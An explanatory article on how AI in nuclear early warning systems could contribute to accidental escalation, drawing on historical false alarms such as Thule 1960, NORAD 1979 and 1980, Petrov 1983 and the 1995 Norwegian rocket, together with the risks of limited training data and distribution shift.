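# How AI in nuclear early warning could lead to accidental nuclear escalation

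## How do nuclear early warning systems work, and where does AI enter them?

Nuclear early warning systems detect a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight and report it to the leaders who must decide how to respond. They consist of infrared satellites, ground radars, computers that process the data from both, and people who judge whether the result is believable. Early warning is the first part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the larger system through which leaders receive a warning, confer, decide and send orders to their forces. A warning system can miss a real attack (a false negative) or warn of an attack that is not happening (a false alert). A leader who believed a false alert could start a nuclear war by ordering a strike meant as retaliation.

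Some militaries are now adding artificial intelligence to help process and interpret warning data. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing in June 2025 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that all nine nuclear-armed states are both modernizing their nuclear forces and investing in military AI. Security researchers describe three ways this could lead to a mistaken nuclear strike. The software could help produce a false alert from incomplete information, an adversary could tamper with the software or its data, or a state could misjudge its rival's nuclear threshold, the conditions under which that rival would use nuclear weapons. In each case a person orders the strike because of wrong information or a wrong belief, so these risks are separate from the risk of machines launching weapons by themselves.

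### From the launch to the president's desk

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts for the rest of its flight. While the engines burn, the exhaust is hot enough for an infrared sensor in orbit to pick it out against the Earth, so satellites are the first to detect a launch. Once the engines cut out, older warning satellites have little left to track. Ground radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, so it can track a cold warhead, but only after the warhead climbs above the radar's horizon. For an intercontinental missile, which flies for roughly half an hour, that happens many minutes after launch.

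The American early warning system is the best documented. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces its growth from the first missile-warning radars in the 1950s. In 1970 the United States added the Defense Support Program, a constellation of infrared satellites, and more radar sites followed. In September 2025 Space Operations Command, then the part of the US Space Force in charge of the warning units, said that one of them, Mission Delta 4 in Colorado, ran three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar. The last two Defense Support Program satellites went into a graveyard orbit in September 2026, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026), while the Space Force prepares to field their successors.

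Infrared sensors respond to heat from any source, so older satellites detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions as well as Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Software on the ground therefore has to sort the raw detections, link successive ones into a track (an estimated path of a moving object), and pass the plausible tracks to an operator. Most of the AI discussed below enters at this step.

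Operators then pass the reports they believe to a warning center. In the United States that center belongs to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which judges whether the report describes a real attack and, if so, how large it is and where it is heading. NORAD does not command nuclear weapons. Hays explains that during the Cold War the United States deliberately separated the detection and assessment of an attack from the Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out the response, to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch. (US Strategic Command replaced the Strategic Air Command in 1992.) If NORAD finds the warning credible, officers call a conference with senior advisers and the president, who alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons.

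Hays says the whole system rests on two requirements, that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that nobody can ever use them without that order. Early warning serves both, but they conflict, because a system tuned to miss no attack will produce more false alarms.

### Two kinds of sensor and two kinds of error

The main technical defense against a false alert is dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might fool an infrared satellite, but it will not return a radar echo. A flock of birds or a rising moon might confuse a radar, but neither has the hot rocket plume that an infrared satellite detects. If the two kinds of sensor fail for unrelated reasons, they are far less likely to show the same false attack at once than either is to fail alone.

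It is less clear how binding the practice is. Hays writes that the United States formalized it as a requirement, but adds in a footnote that the term for it appears in no unclassified US government document. The Pentagon handbook he cites calls for "two independent information sources using different physical principles" because they help clarify the situation and make an assessment as credible as possible. This is good advice for an analyst, but on its face it does not forbid a president to act on one source.

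The practice also has two limits. Radar confirmation comes late, so waiting for it uses up a good part of the time available for a decision. And two independent sensors protect only against errors that start in a sensor. A training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 fed false warnings into the American system downstream of the satellites and radars, which could not prevent them. Software that merges satellite and radar data is also downstream of the sensors, so they cannot prevent its errors either.

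Suppose a program gives every heat source it detects a score from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles a missile, and an operator sees everything that scores above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff reduces false negatives, which are real missiles the operator isn't shown, but increases false alerts from fires and reflections. Raising it has the opposite effect. As long as some harmless events look more like missiles than some missiles do, no cutoff can eliminate both errors, though better sensors or software can reduce both.

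Harmless events vastly outnumber real ones. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an article for the Space Force's acquisition arm, reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. If both figures count the same things, only five or six of the 6,500 are real. Nearly all the rest are false tracks, a routine nuisance that goes no further than an operator's console. Here, a false alert means the very rare one that still looks like an attack as it moves up toward the people who can order a launch.

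The danger of a false alert depends on whether a state would fire before the incoming warheads land, which is called launch on warning. The argument for doing so is that missile silos are at fixed locations known to the enemy, so a leader who waits for the first explosions may lose the silos and everything in them. But a leader who launches this early has only the warning to go on. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that some nuclear decisions could take days or weeks, while launch on warning may leave only minutes. According to SIPRI's paper, the window is expected to be even shorter for neighbors such as India and Pakistan, because missiles would reach their targets much sooner.

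A state that can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate has a second-strike capability. Its leaders can doubt a warning and wait, because they don't need to launch before the attack lands. States usually rely on submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers for this, since an attacker has trouble finding them. The danger of a false alert therefore depends partly on factors outside the warning system, including how confident a leader is that the submarines will survive.

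### The United States, Russia and China

Russia, like the United States, operates infrared warning satellites and a chain of large ground radars. Both countries keep some of their missiles ready to fire within minutes, which gives them the option of launching on warning but doesn't commit them to it. China started later and has been building its own warning satellites and radars. In its yearly reports on the Chinese military, the US Defense Department assesses that China is also moving toward a launch-on-warning posture, though China publishes little about its nuclear forces.

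China's declared policy is no first use, meaning that it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. Russia and the United States both reserve the option of using nuclear weapons first, against a broad range of nuclear and non-nuclear threats, according to SIPRI. Russia's November 2024 policy document lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions in which it might use nuclear weapons, so this condition depends on whether Russia judges the data to be reliable.

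China's no-first-use policy helps much less with a false alert than with a conventional war that is going badly. SIPRI's paper suggests that a state with such a policy may be less inclined to escalate, which seems right for the conventional war. But a leader who believes that nuclear missiles are on their way also believes that the other side has already gone first, and would see a launch as consistent with the policy. China's habit of waiting more likely protected it in the past than its pledge did, and launch on warning would erode that protection.

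The same American satellites also serve conventional war. SIPRI cites them as an example of entanglement, the use of the same equipment for nuclear and non-nuclear missions, because they detect both kinds of attack and can trigger missile defenses. So AI that the Pentagon buys to help shoot down conventional missiles may end up processing the data also used to detect a nuclear attack.

### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

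Chernavskikh and Palayer say nuclear escalation occurs when a conventional conflict intensifies or expands until it crosses what at least one party sees as a critical threshold, and ends in the use of nuclear weapons. They classify it by intention. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, and inadvertent when a state's actions lead to escalation it did not expect, probably because they crossed a rival's threshold. It is accidental when it results from mistaken or unauthorized actions.

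A launch in response to a false alert counts as accidental escalation, though the term fits a little awkwardly. The leader launches deliberately, and everyone in the chain of command follows the procedures exactly, but the leader mistakenly believes an attack is under way. A false alert could also arrive in peacetime, when there is no conventional conflict to escalate, although a warning is surely easier to believe during a war or a crisis.

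Inadvertent escalation happens when a state misjudges its rival's threshold for using nuclear weapons. For example, it bombs a radar, disables a satellite or sinks a submarine, expecting a conventional reply, but its rival interprets this as the start of an attack on its own nuclear forces. This can happen even when both sides have accurate information about the event, because they disagree about what it meant.

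Tampering can cause either accidental or inadvertent escalation. If an intruder plants false signals and the victim launches in response, the victim's escalation is accidental. If the victim discovers the intrusion and concludes that someone is blinding its warning system before a first strike, the intruder has escalated inadvertently. SIPRI's paper describes an example of inadvertent escalation in which a state uses AI in a cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces, and the target responds as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack. If a third party tampered to start a war between two other states, it would be escalating on purpose, but the state that fired would still be acting by mistake.

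### What "AI" means in a warning system

Much of the disagreement over whether nuclear warning already uses AI comes from the term "AI", which covers very different kinds of programs. The oldest kind follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For example, the program flags a heat source if it is brighter than a certain value, moves at a speed within a certain range and follows a path that a rocket could follow. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can read the rules to see why. Many people would simply call this automation, but *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a technical primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls it rule-based AI. It states that missile-warning systems rely on such programs to identify a missile's launch and trajectory, and that human operators then validate the result.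 It adds that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow and verify.

A machine-learning classifier learns its rules from examples. Engineers show it thousands of past tracks, labeled as missiles or as something else, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It can then detect combinations of speed, brightness and shape that no one specified in advance. In deep learning, the numbers are arranged in many successive layers, which makes the program better at recognizing complex patterns but much harder to inspect. A classifier's accuracy also depends on its examples, which is a serious limitation in early warning because the most important task is to recognize a nuclear missile attack, and none has ever happened.

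Either kind of program can do sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors and sources into one assessment. NORAD's sensor fusion tool, Pathfinder, draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors whose data used to stay in separate systems, according to Mishra and Reiner. Operators with a single picture can assess a threat faster, but they have fewer separate pictures to check against one another.

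Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, write and summarize text. They could affect a nuclear decision indirectly, though nobody has credibly proposed using one to decide whether a blip is a missile. They can help write intelligence summaries, and leaders will interpret a warning differently if a summary has told them to expect an attack. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argues that the risk from such tools is underestimated and more immediate than their distance from the nuclear system suggests, because their output could shape an assessment without anyone further up knowing that a model had contributed to it.

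### What is in service, what is in development and what is only a request

The machine-learning project with the most public detail is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which the defense company Northrop Grumman has been developing for the Space Force. It is meant to reduce the 1,200 false alarms per real event. The program uses dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false in real time. Sodders reports that in a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method could cut false tracks by 80 percent without discarding any real event.

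That is a good result, but an 80 percent cut would still leave about 240 false tracks for each real one. The claim that the program discarded no real missiles is more important, but its strength depends on how many the study contained, and Sodders does not give that number. If real missiles were as rare in the sample as they are in the monthly traffic, there were about 80 of them. Keeping all 80 is statistically compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a program that misses three or four in every hundred. If the engineers included a higher proportion of real launches, the evidence is stronger.

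Accounts also seem to differ on what the program does with a track it rejects. Sodders describes a tool that reduces the number of false events presented to operators, which sounds like a filter. John Stengel, the Northrop executive in charge, told the trade publication C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would label a track as probably not a missile but still show it to an operator, who would make the decision. The difference matters because an operator could catch an error in a labeled track, but would never see the track of a real missile that a filter had mistaken for a fire. The two accounts may describe different stages of the design, or one of them may be imprecise.

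It is unclear whether the software is in use. The Space Force expected to accept it by the second quarter of fiscal 2025 (January to March 2025), but there seems to be no public announcement that it did. Edwards (2026), in *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*, says the service's examples of "mission-specific" AI include systems that help missile-warning operators identify tracked threats. This description fits Northrop's program, but Edwards does not name a product or say that the examples are already running. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still qualifies the software's benefits with "if successful."

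The strongest claim that American missile warning already uses machine learning comes from SciTec, a contractor that sells the technology. On September 23, 2025, the Space Force accepted into operation SciTec's new data-processing software for its warning satellites, part of a program called FORGE. SciTec (2025) announced that the software includes "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that this is dramatically increasing the system's sensitivity, so that it detects more and stealthier threats sooner. Space Operations Command's announcement of the same delivery mentions speed, accuracy and protection against cyberattack, but not AI. It is reasonable to believe that the software has some learned components, but we can't tell from these announcements how much of the processing they do, since the contractor has reasons to use the term "AI" generously and the command has reasons to leave it out.

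SciTec promotes its software's sensitivity, but Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors generate more false tracks. If the same is true of processing software that picks out fainter signals, one AI program will add to the false tracks that the other is meant to reduce. Detection systems normally improve this way, but the number of false tracks an operator sees will depend on how two separately developed programs behave together.

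In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, asked companies for software to maintain a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, called for merging live video, satellite imagery, radar, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. The software would have to show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It would also have to give each alert a confidence score and show its reasoning and data sources.

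The request is notable for asking software to combine intelligence reports with sensor readings. A radar echo is a measurement, while an intelligence report is someone's interpretation, so a single confidence score computed from both may hide how much each contributed. The request sensibly requires the software to show where its data came from, but this helps only if an operator has time to look. It also asks for alerts that can support an analyst who acts on each one, a human who supervises and can step in, or an automated workflow. Companies had until September 24 to respond, so the request describes desired capabilities, and no such system exists yet. Its text does not mention nuclear warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the Defense News report on the request, relates it to the shortage of interceptors such as the Patriot, a problem of conventional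 air defense. The connection to nuclear warning is a plausible inference from entanglement.

Official statements have moved in the same direction. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and he spoke of opportunities to adopt them into the architecture of nuclear systems. He also promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. Read literally, "informing" extends the promise to early warning, whose purpose is to inform the president. That would rule out a fully automated path from sensor to president, but a human could still approve whatever the software produces.

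Experts outside the classified world disagree about how far this has gone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes an unclassified February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists. They broadly agreed that AI is already part of American nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signal processing, and believed most of it was rule-based. They thought the military was probably exploring machine learning, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, which includes language models. Seven months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems.

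Taken literally, these two claims cannot both be right, and Shanahan's is harder to defend. Detection and warning come first in the official list of NC3's functions, which Hays reproduces, and in testimony that Shanahan quotes in part, Cotton stated an intent to bring AI into nuclear systems. Shanahan's claim makes more sense if it refers to learned models in the decision procedures themselves, for which there is no public evidence. On that reading, the disagreement is mostly about which systems belong to NC3 and whether hand-written rules count as AI.

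The rest is secret or unknown even to specialists. No public source gives error rates for the American warning system as a whole, with or without machine learning. The workshop's participants knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3. They also noted that much of the existing equipment is too old to run modern AI, which may slow adoption more than any policy does. Even less is public about AI in Russian and Chinese missile warning. The participants feared that states would assume the worst where they lacked information, for instance that a rival had connected its early warning system to an automated launch system.

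## What happened in past false alarms, and what stopped them?

Error rates for today's American warning system are secret, but Congress published some figures for 1979 and early 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated two false alerts from June 1980, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gives how often officers had held conference calls about a possible attack. The calls had three levels. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the command posts compared their data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, and the forces took first steps to survive an attack. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

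From January 1979 through June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences. They held another 147, nearly two a week, to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. They held only four threat assessment conferences, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to threaten an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched off Oregon. That alarm reached Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that he had wondered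 "how to use the remaining four or five minutes."

Faults in NORAD's own equipment led to the other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980. Both incidents are among the five best-known false alarms.

### The Moon over Thule, October 1960

On October 5, 1960, the radar at Thule in northern Greenland had been in service for four days when it detected the rising Moon. The echoes raised the alarm at NORAD to five, the highest level at the time, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history of the radar network.

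An echo from the Moon takes 2.6 seconds to return, as Time's *Reaching for the Moon* explained, and by then the radar had sent many more pulses. The equipment matched the echo to a recent pulse, so the delay looked short and the object seemed to be thousands of kilometers away instead of hundreds of thousands. The designers had not foreseen this. The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but Ray's summary of the requirement does not mention the Moon. Thule also lacked the tracking radar meant to reduce false alarms, because a spending cap had delayed it until 1961. No warning satellites were in service, so NORAD had no other kind of sensor to check the radar against.

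Ray writes that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computers never predicted where the missiles would land. The timing was also wrong for a missile, because the Moon took 20 minutes to climb from the lower of the radar's two beams to the upper one, and a missile would take a minute or two.

Stone and Banner give a different account in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, and date it a month earlier. They write that an Air Force captain at Thule suspected a malfunction, switched off the transmitter for the sector producing the alarms, and saw the echoes stop. This proved that the signals were echoes of the radar's own pulses, but a missile's echoes would have stopped too, so the captain must have had another reason to suspect the Moon. A popular version adds that NORAD's deputy commander asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita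 Khrushchev, was and learned that he was in New York, which made an attack that day unlikely. Khrushchev was in New York, at the United Nations, but Ray does not mention the deputy commander asking about him.

Accounts also differ on how far the alarm spread. Stone and Banner say officers had to confirm an alert by telephone with the radar site before it could go to the president or the bomber force, while *Time* described bombers waiting on runways across the continent. In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) notes that some versions describe calm checking and others a sense of panic. None of these accounts describes the alarm reaching President Eisenhower.

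Engineers solved the problem by changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds, so that an echo from the Moon came back on a frequency the receiver was no longer using. Ray reports that electrical interference from vehicles near the antennas later caused false alarms because it looked like missiles, and that satellites and their fragments then set off alarms at both Thule and a second site in Alaska.

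### The simulated attack at NORAD, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and two Pentagon command centers showed a massive Soviet missile attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the pattern was that of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and missile silos. The pattern looked realistic because it came from software written to simulate such a strike.

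NORAD was testing its computers with a simulated attack when the simulation somehow moved onto the live warning displays, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and "training tape" became the usual shorthand for the incident, but the collection calls this a distortion. Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

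The alarm triggered a larger military response than the 1960 alarm did. Missile crews went on heightened alert, and bomber crews went to their planes. At least ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board. After six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles, leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

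Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, gives a more alarming account in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. Odom called Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard about these private conversations from Brzezinski, so his account is secondhand, and its numbers differ from the 1,400 missiles in the Archive's later summary.

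Five days after the alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger." NORAD built a separate site for testing software so that test data could not enter the live system again.

### The 46-cent chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on June 3, 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers called NORAD, which had detected nothing. The duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board and start their engines, because an attack could destroy any aircraft left on the ground. The display cleared and then showed a launch of intercontinental missiles. Soon a Pentagon command center also received warnings of submarine-launched missiles.

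The fault was in the equipment NORAD used to send messages. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD staff could not see the error because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognized the data as false within minutes. Displays fed directly by the satellites and radars showed no missiles, the numbers didn't follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers.

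It still took about half an hour to close the incident, according to the timeline in Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*, a Pentagon talking paper. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference set off standard precautions, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat.

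To find the fault, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration on June 6. The false warnings returned, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the filler messages, added error checks and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Defense Secretary Harold Brown still warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

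### Petrov and the five missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. His computers reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more, and rated the warning highly reliable.

The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space instead of the bright Earth. That night the Sun, the satellite and the missile fields happened to line up, which made sunlight reflecting off high clouds look like rocket exhaust.

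Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. In interviews from the 1990s on, he gave several reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and this alarm showed only five. He also distrusted the satellite system, which he knew had gone into service with flaws. Ground radars had detected nothing, although this proved little so early in a missile's flight. He said he had been only about 50 percent confident, and was sure only once the missiles should have landed. Petrov's former commander, General Yuri Votintsev, confirmed in the 1990s that the alarm had happened, but the account of Petrov's reasoning comes from Petrov himself, years later.

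### The Norwegian research rocket, January 1995

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was bigger and flew higher than earlier research rockets from the site. A Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it, and its early flight resembled that of an American missile launched from a submarine. Russian planners had long worried that a single missile might explode high above the country and blind its radars just before a larger attack.

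Norway had announced the launch to Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for communicating with commanders during an attack. After tracking the rocket for several minutes, the Russians could see that it was not heading toward Russia. It came down near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch. The radar had tracked a real rocket correctly, so a more accurate sensor would not have prevented the alarm.

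### Which of these checks could AI supply?

Comparing the warnings with independent sensor data showed that both the 1979 and 1980 alarms were false. Software can make this comparison faster than people can, without machine learning. But people's ability to check a warning themselves depends on how designers arrange the data. Officers at the Strategic Air Command caught the chip's errors because some sensor data reached them separately from NORAD's messages. If a program had merged both streams before anyone saw them, the officers would have had nothing to compare.

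Software would also be good at noticing that a warning makes no physical sense. It could have flagged missiles that took 20 minutes to cross from one radar beam to the next, or missile counts that changed at random. This check would not have caught the 1979 false alarm, because NORAD's simulation was designed to look like a coherent attack. A program that checked radar tracks against announced launches might have helped most in 1995, if someone had entered Norway's notice.

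Petrov's reasoning about the size of the attack is harder to automate. An engineer could write a rule that reduces confidence in, for example, any warning of fewer than 50 missiles. But in 1995 a single missile worried the Russians, because a small first salvo might have been intended to blind them. A small number of missiles can therefore be a reason either to doubt an attack or to fear one. To tell which, an officer needs some idea of what the enemy is trying to do, and a classifier has no real attacks to learn that from.

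Knowledge of politics can also mislead. A language model could have used Khrushchev's presence in New York during the 1960 false alarm as evidence against an attack. But documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike in 1983. A program that gave more weight to political tension would have been more likely to treat that year's satellite warning as real.

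Petrov also knew that his equipment was unreliable, though its reliability rating did not reflect this. Wright reports that the Thule radar gave its false alarm with 99.9 percent certainty. Such figures reflect the errors that designers have anticipated, so they are least trustworthy when something unexpected happens. A machine-learning classifier can likewise give a high confidence score to an input unlike anything in its training data. Software that flags unfamiliar inputs would help, but engineers can test it only on the kinds of input they have thought of.

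*Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) argues that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed protocol and passed the alarm on to his superiors. That depends on the protocol, since a program required to confirm every satellite warning by radar would not have passed the alarm on either, even without any insight into American strategy. The argument is stronger for situations that no rule covers, where a person can still telephone a colleague, try switching off a transmitter or decide that the evidence as a whole makes no sense.

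### How close did these alarms come to war?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable step. A commentator for Warrior Maven, a defense website, cites their report to argue that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated", and notes that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. This argument is strong for June 1980, when officers doubted the warning almost at once, but weaker for 1979 if Gates's story is accurate, since Brzezinski was about to call the president without one.

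Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, is less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the same errors could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the Soviet test that caused a threat assessment conference took place less than three months before the chip failed. If the two had coincided, the satellites and radars would have shown real missiles, and officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the false ones.

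Precautions on one side could also alarm the other. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own, starting a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Hart and Goldwater raised the opposite concern, that officers busy tracing false data might have been slow to recognize a real attack that followed it.

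People disagree about what would have happened in 1983 if Petrov had reported the attack as real. Tegmark suggests that without him there might already have been a global nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations rejected this view in 2006. It said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would consider using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single source, and that several systems, including ground radars, would have to confirm an attack. Pavel Podvig, a physicist who studies Russia's nuclear forces, has also argued that Soviet commanders would have waited for the radars. If so, a mistake by Petrov would have caused a frightening quarter of an hour, and perhaps a visible Soviet alert, until the radars found nothing.

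This seems the more likely outcome, since the satellites were new and the Soviet Union had built its radars partly to check for such an attack. But the Russian government has an interest in making its procedures sound reliable, and a requirement to wait is only useful if frightened leaders obey it. Petrov's judgment still mattered, because it meant the leaders never had to decide whether to wait.

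The Norwegian rocket alarm is hard to rank by seriousness. It is the only one of the five alarms known to have reached a head of state while still in progress. But Russia's relations with the United States were fairly good, there was only one rocket, and the Russians soon saw where it was going. Skeptics also suspect that Yeltsin, then under heavy criticism for the war in Chechnya, exaggerated the episode.

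Only averted disasters are available for study, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left few people to study it. The fact that something stopped every known false alarm therefore doesn't show that something always will. The American counts are also weak evidence that the risk was low. If each of the 147 evaluations of possible threats had carried a one-in-50 chance of leading to war, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through all of them without one. Nobody argues that the risk was anywhere near that high, but the clean record alone is not enough to conclude that it was much lower.

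The record is also incomplete. The public did not learn of a smaller false alert on May 28, 1980 until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. Far less is public about Soviet false alarms, and there seems to be no Soviet or Russian equivalent of the 1980 Senate figures.

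## How could AI raise a false alert from incomplete information?

A machine-learning program can raise a false alert even when every sensor works and nobody has tampered with the data. It may meet an event that its training examples did not cover, or treat missing information as evidence. Military planners have long accepted that some false reports are unavoidable. Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a redacted 2011 instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command. According to Hayes (2026) in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, the instruction lists aurora, solar glare and interference as background noise that can resemble a launch, and it states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated." A newer instruction may have replaced it, but these sources of noise still exist.

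### Learning about an attack that has never happened

Critics of AI in early warning often point to the shortage of real data on nuclear war. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, says this shortage makes such systems harder to train. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington think tank, warns that it could also lead a warning program to false conclusions that appear accurate.

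Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent preemptive nuclear attack, a point that *Out of the Loop Again* repeats. They were discussing only software that would predict an attack before any launch, from troop movements and other intelligence. Software that decides whether a heat source is a missile has far more data to learn from, because states test ballistic missiles, companies launch satellites, and armies fire conventional missiles in wars. Northrop Grumman's study for the Space Force used more than 100,000 real and false tracks. But nobody has a recording of hundreds of nuclear missiles launching at once, or of the preparations that would come first.

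Engineers can fill such gaps with simulations. *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026) describes one way to do this for software that finds methane leaks in satellite data. Only a limited number of real scenes were available, so the researchers inserted simulated plumes of wind-blown gas into real satellite measurements. Developers of warning software could similarly insert simulated missiles into real infrared footage, keeping the real clouds and reflections in the background.

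This method is weak because a simulated attack contains only what its designers expect an enemy to do. In computer security, where researchers often train programs on simulated attacks, *On the use of neurosymbolic AI for defending against cyber attacks* (2024) reports that promising results on synthetic data tend not to carry over to real settings. Missile-warning software should do better at recognizing a single rocket, since rockets obey known physics, but simulating an enemy's plan of attack takes as much guesswork as simulating a hacker.

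Missing data on real attacks may contribute less to false alerts than missing data on rare, harmless events, because a false alert usually starts with something harmless. The Space Force has data on an enormous number of ordinary false tracks, but a few years of data might not include anything like the rare alignment of Sun, satellite and clouds that fooled the Soviet system in 1983. Simulation doesn't solve this problem, because engineers can simulate only the events they foresee.

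Mistakes in the training labels are another source of error. *Characterization of Industrial Smoke Plumes from Remote Sensing Data* (2020) describes a neural network that searches satellite images for factory smoke. The researchers found that most of its false positives came from images that people had mislabeled. A missile-warning program presumably learns in part from operators' past judgments about which tracks were real, so it could learn their mistakes too.

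### When conditions change

AI programs often become less accurate when the data they receive in use differ from their training data, a problem called distribution shift. Mishra and Reiner note that narrow AI (software built for one task) often needs retraining when its environment changes. In early warning, the sensors, the missiles and the harmless background all change.

New sensors cause the most predictable shift in the data. The successors to the Defense Support Program satellites will record the same forest fire with different sharpness and sensitivity, so a classifier trained on data from the old satellites could become less accurate with the new ones, even though the hardware is better. Engineers could retrain it, but they would have to do so before the new satellites had recorded many real launches.

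New missiles are more likely to cause a false negative than a false alert, because the program will tend to miss types of objects it has not encountered before. False alerts will come mostly from new harmless objects, such as an unfamiliar commercial rocket. Developers who worry about missing a new kind of missile can lower the program's cutoff for raising an alert, but this will also cause more false alerts.

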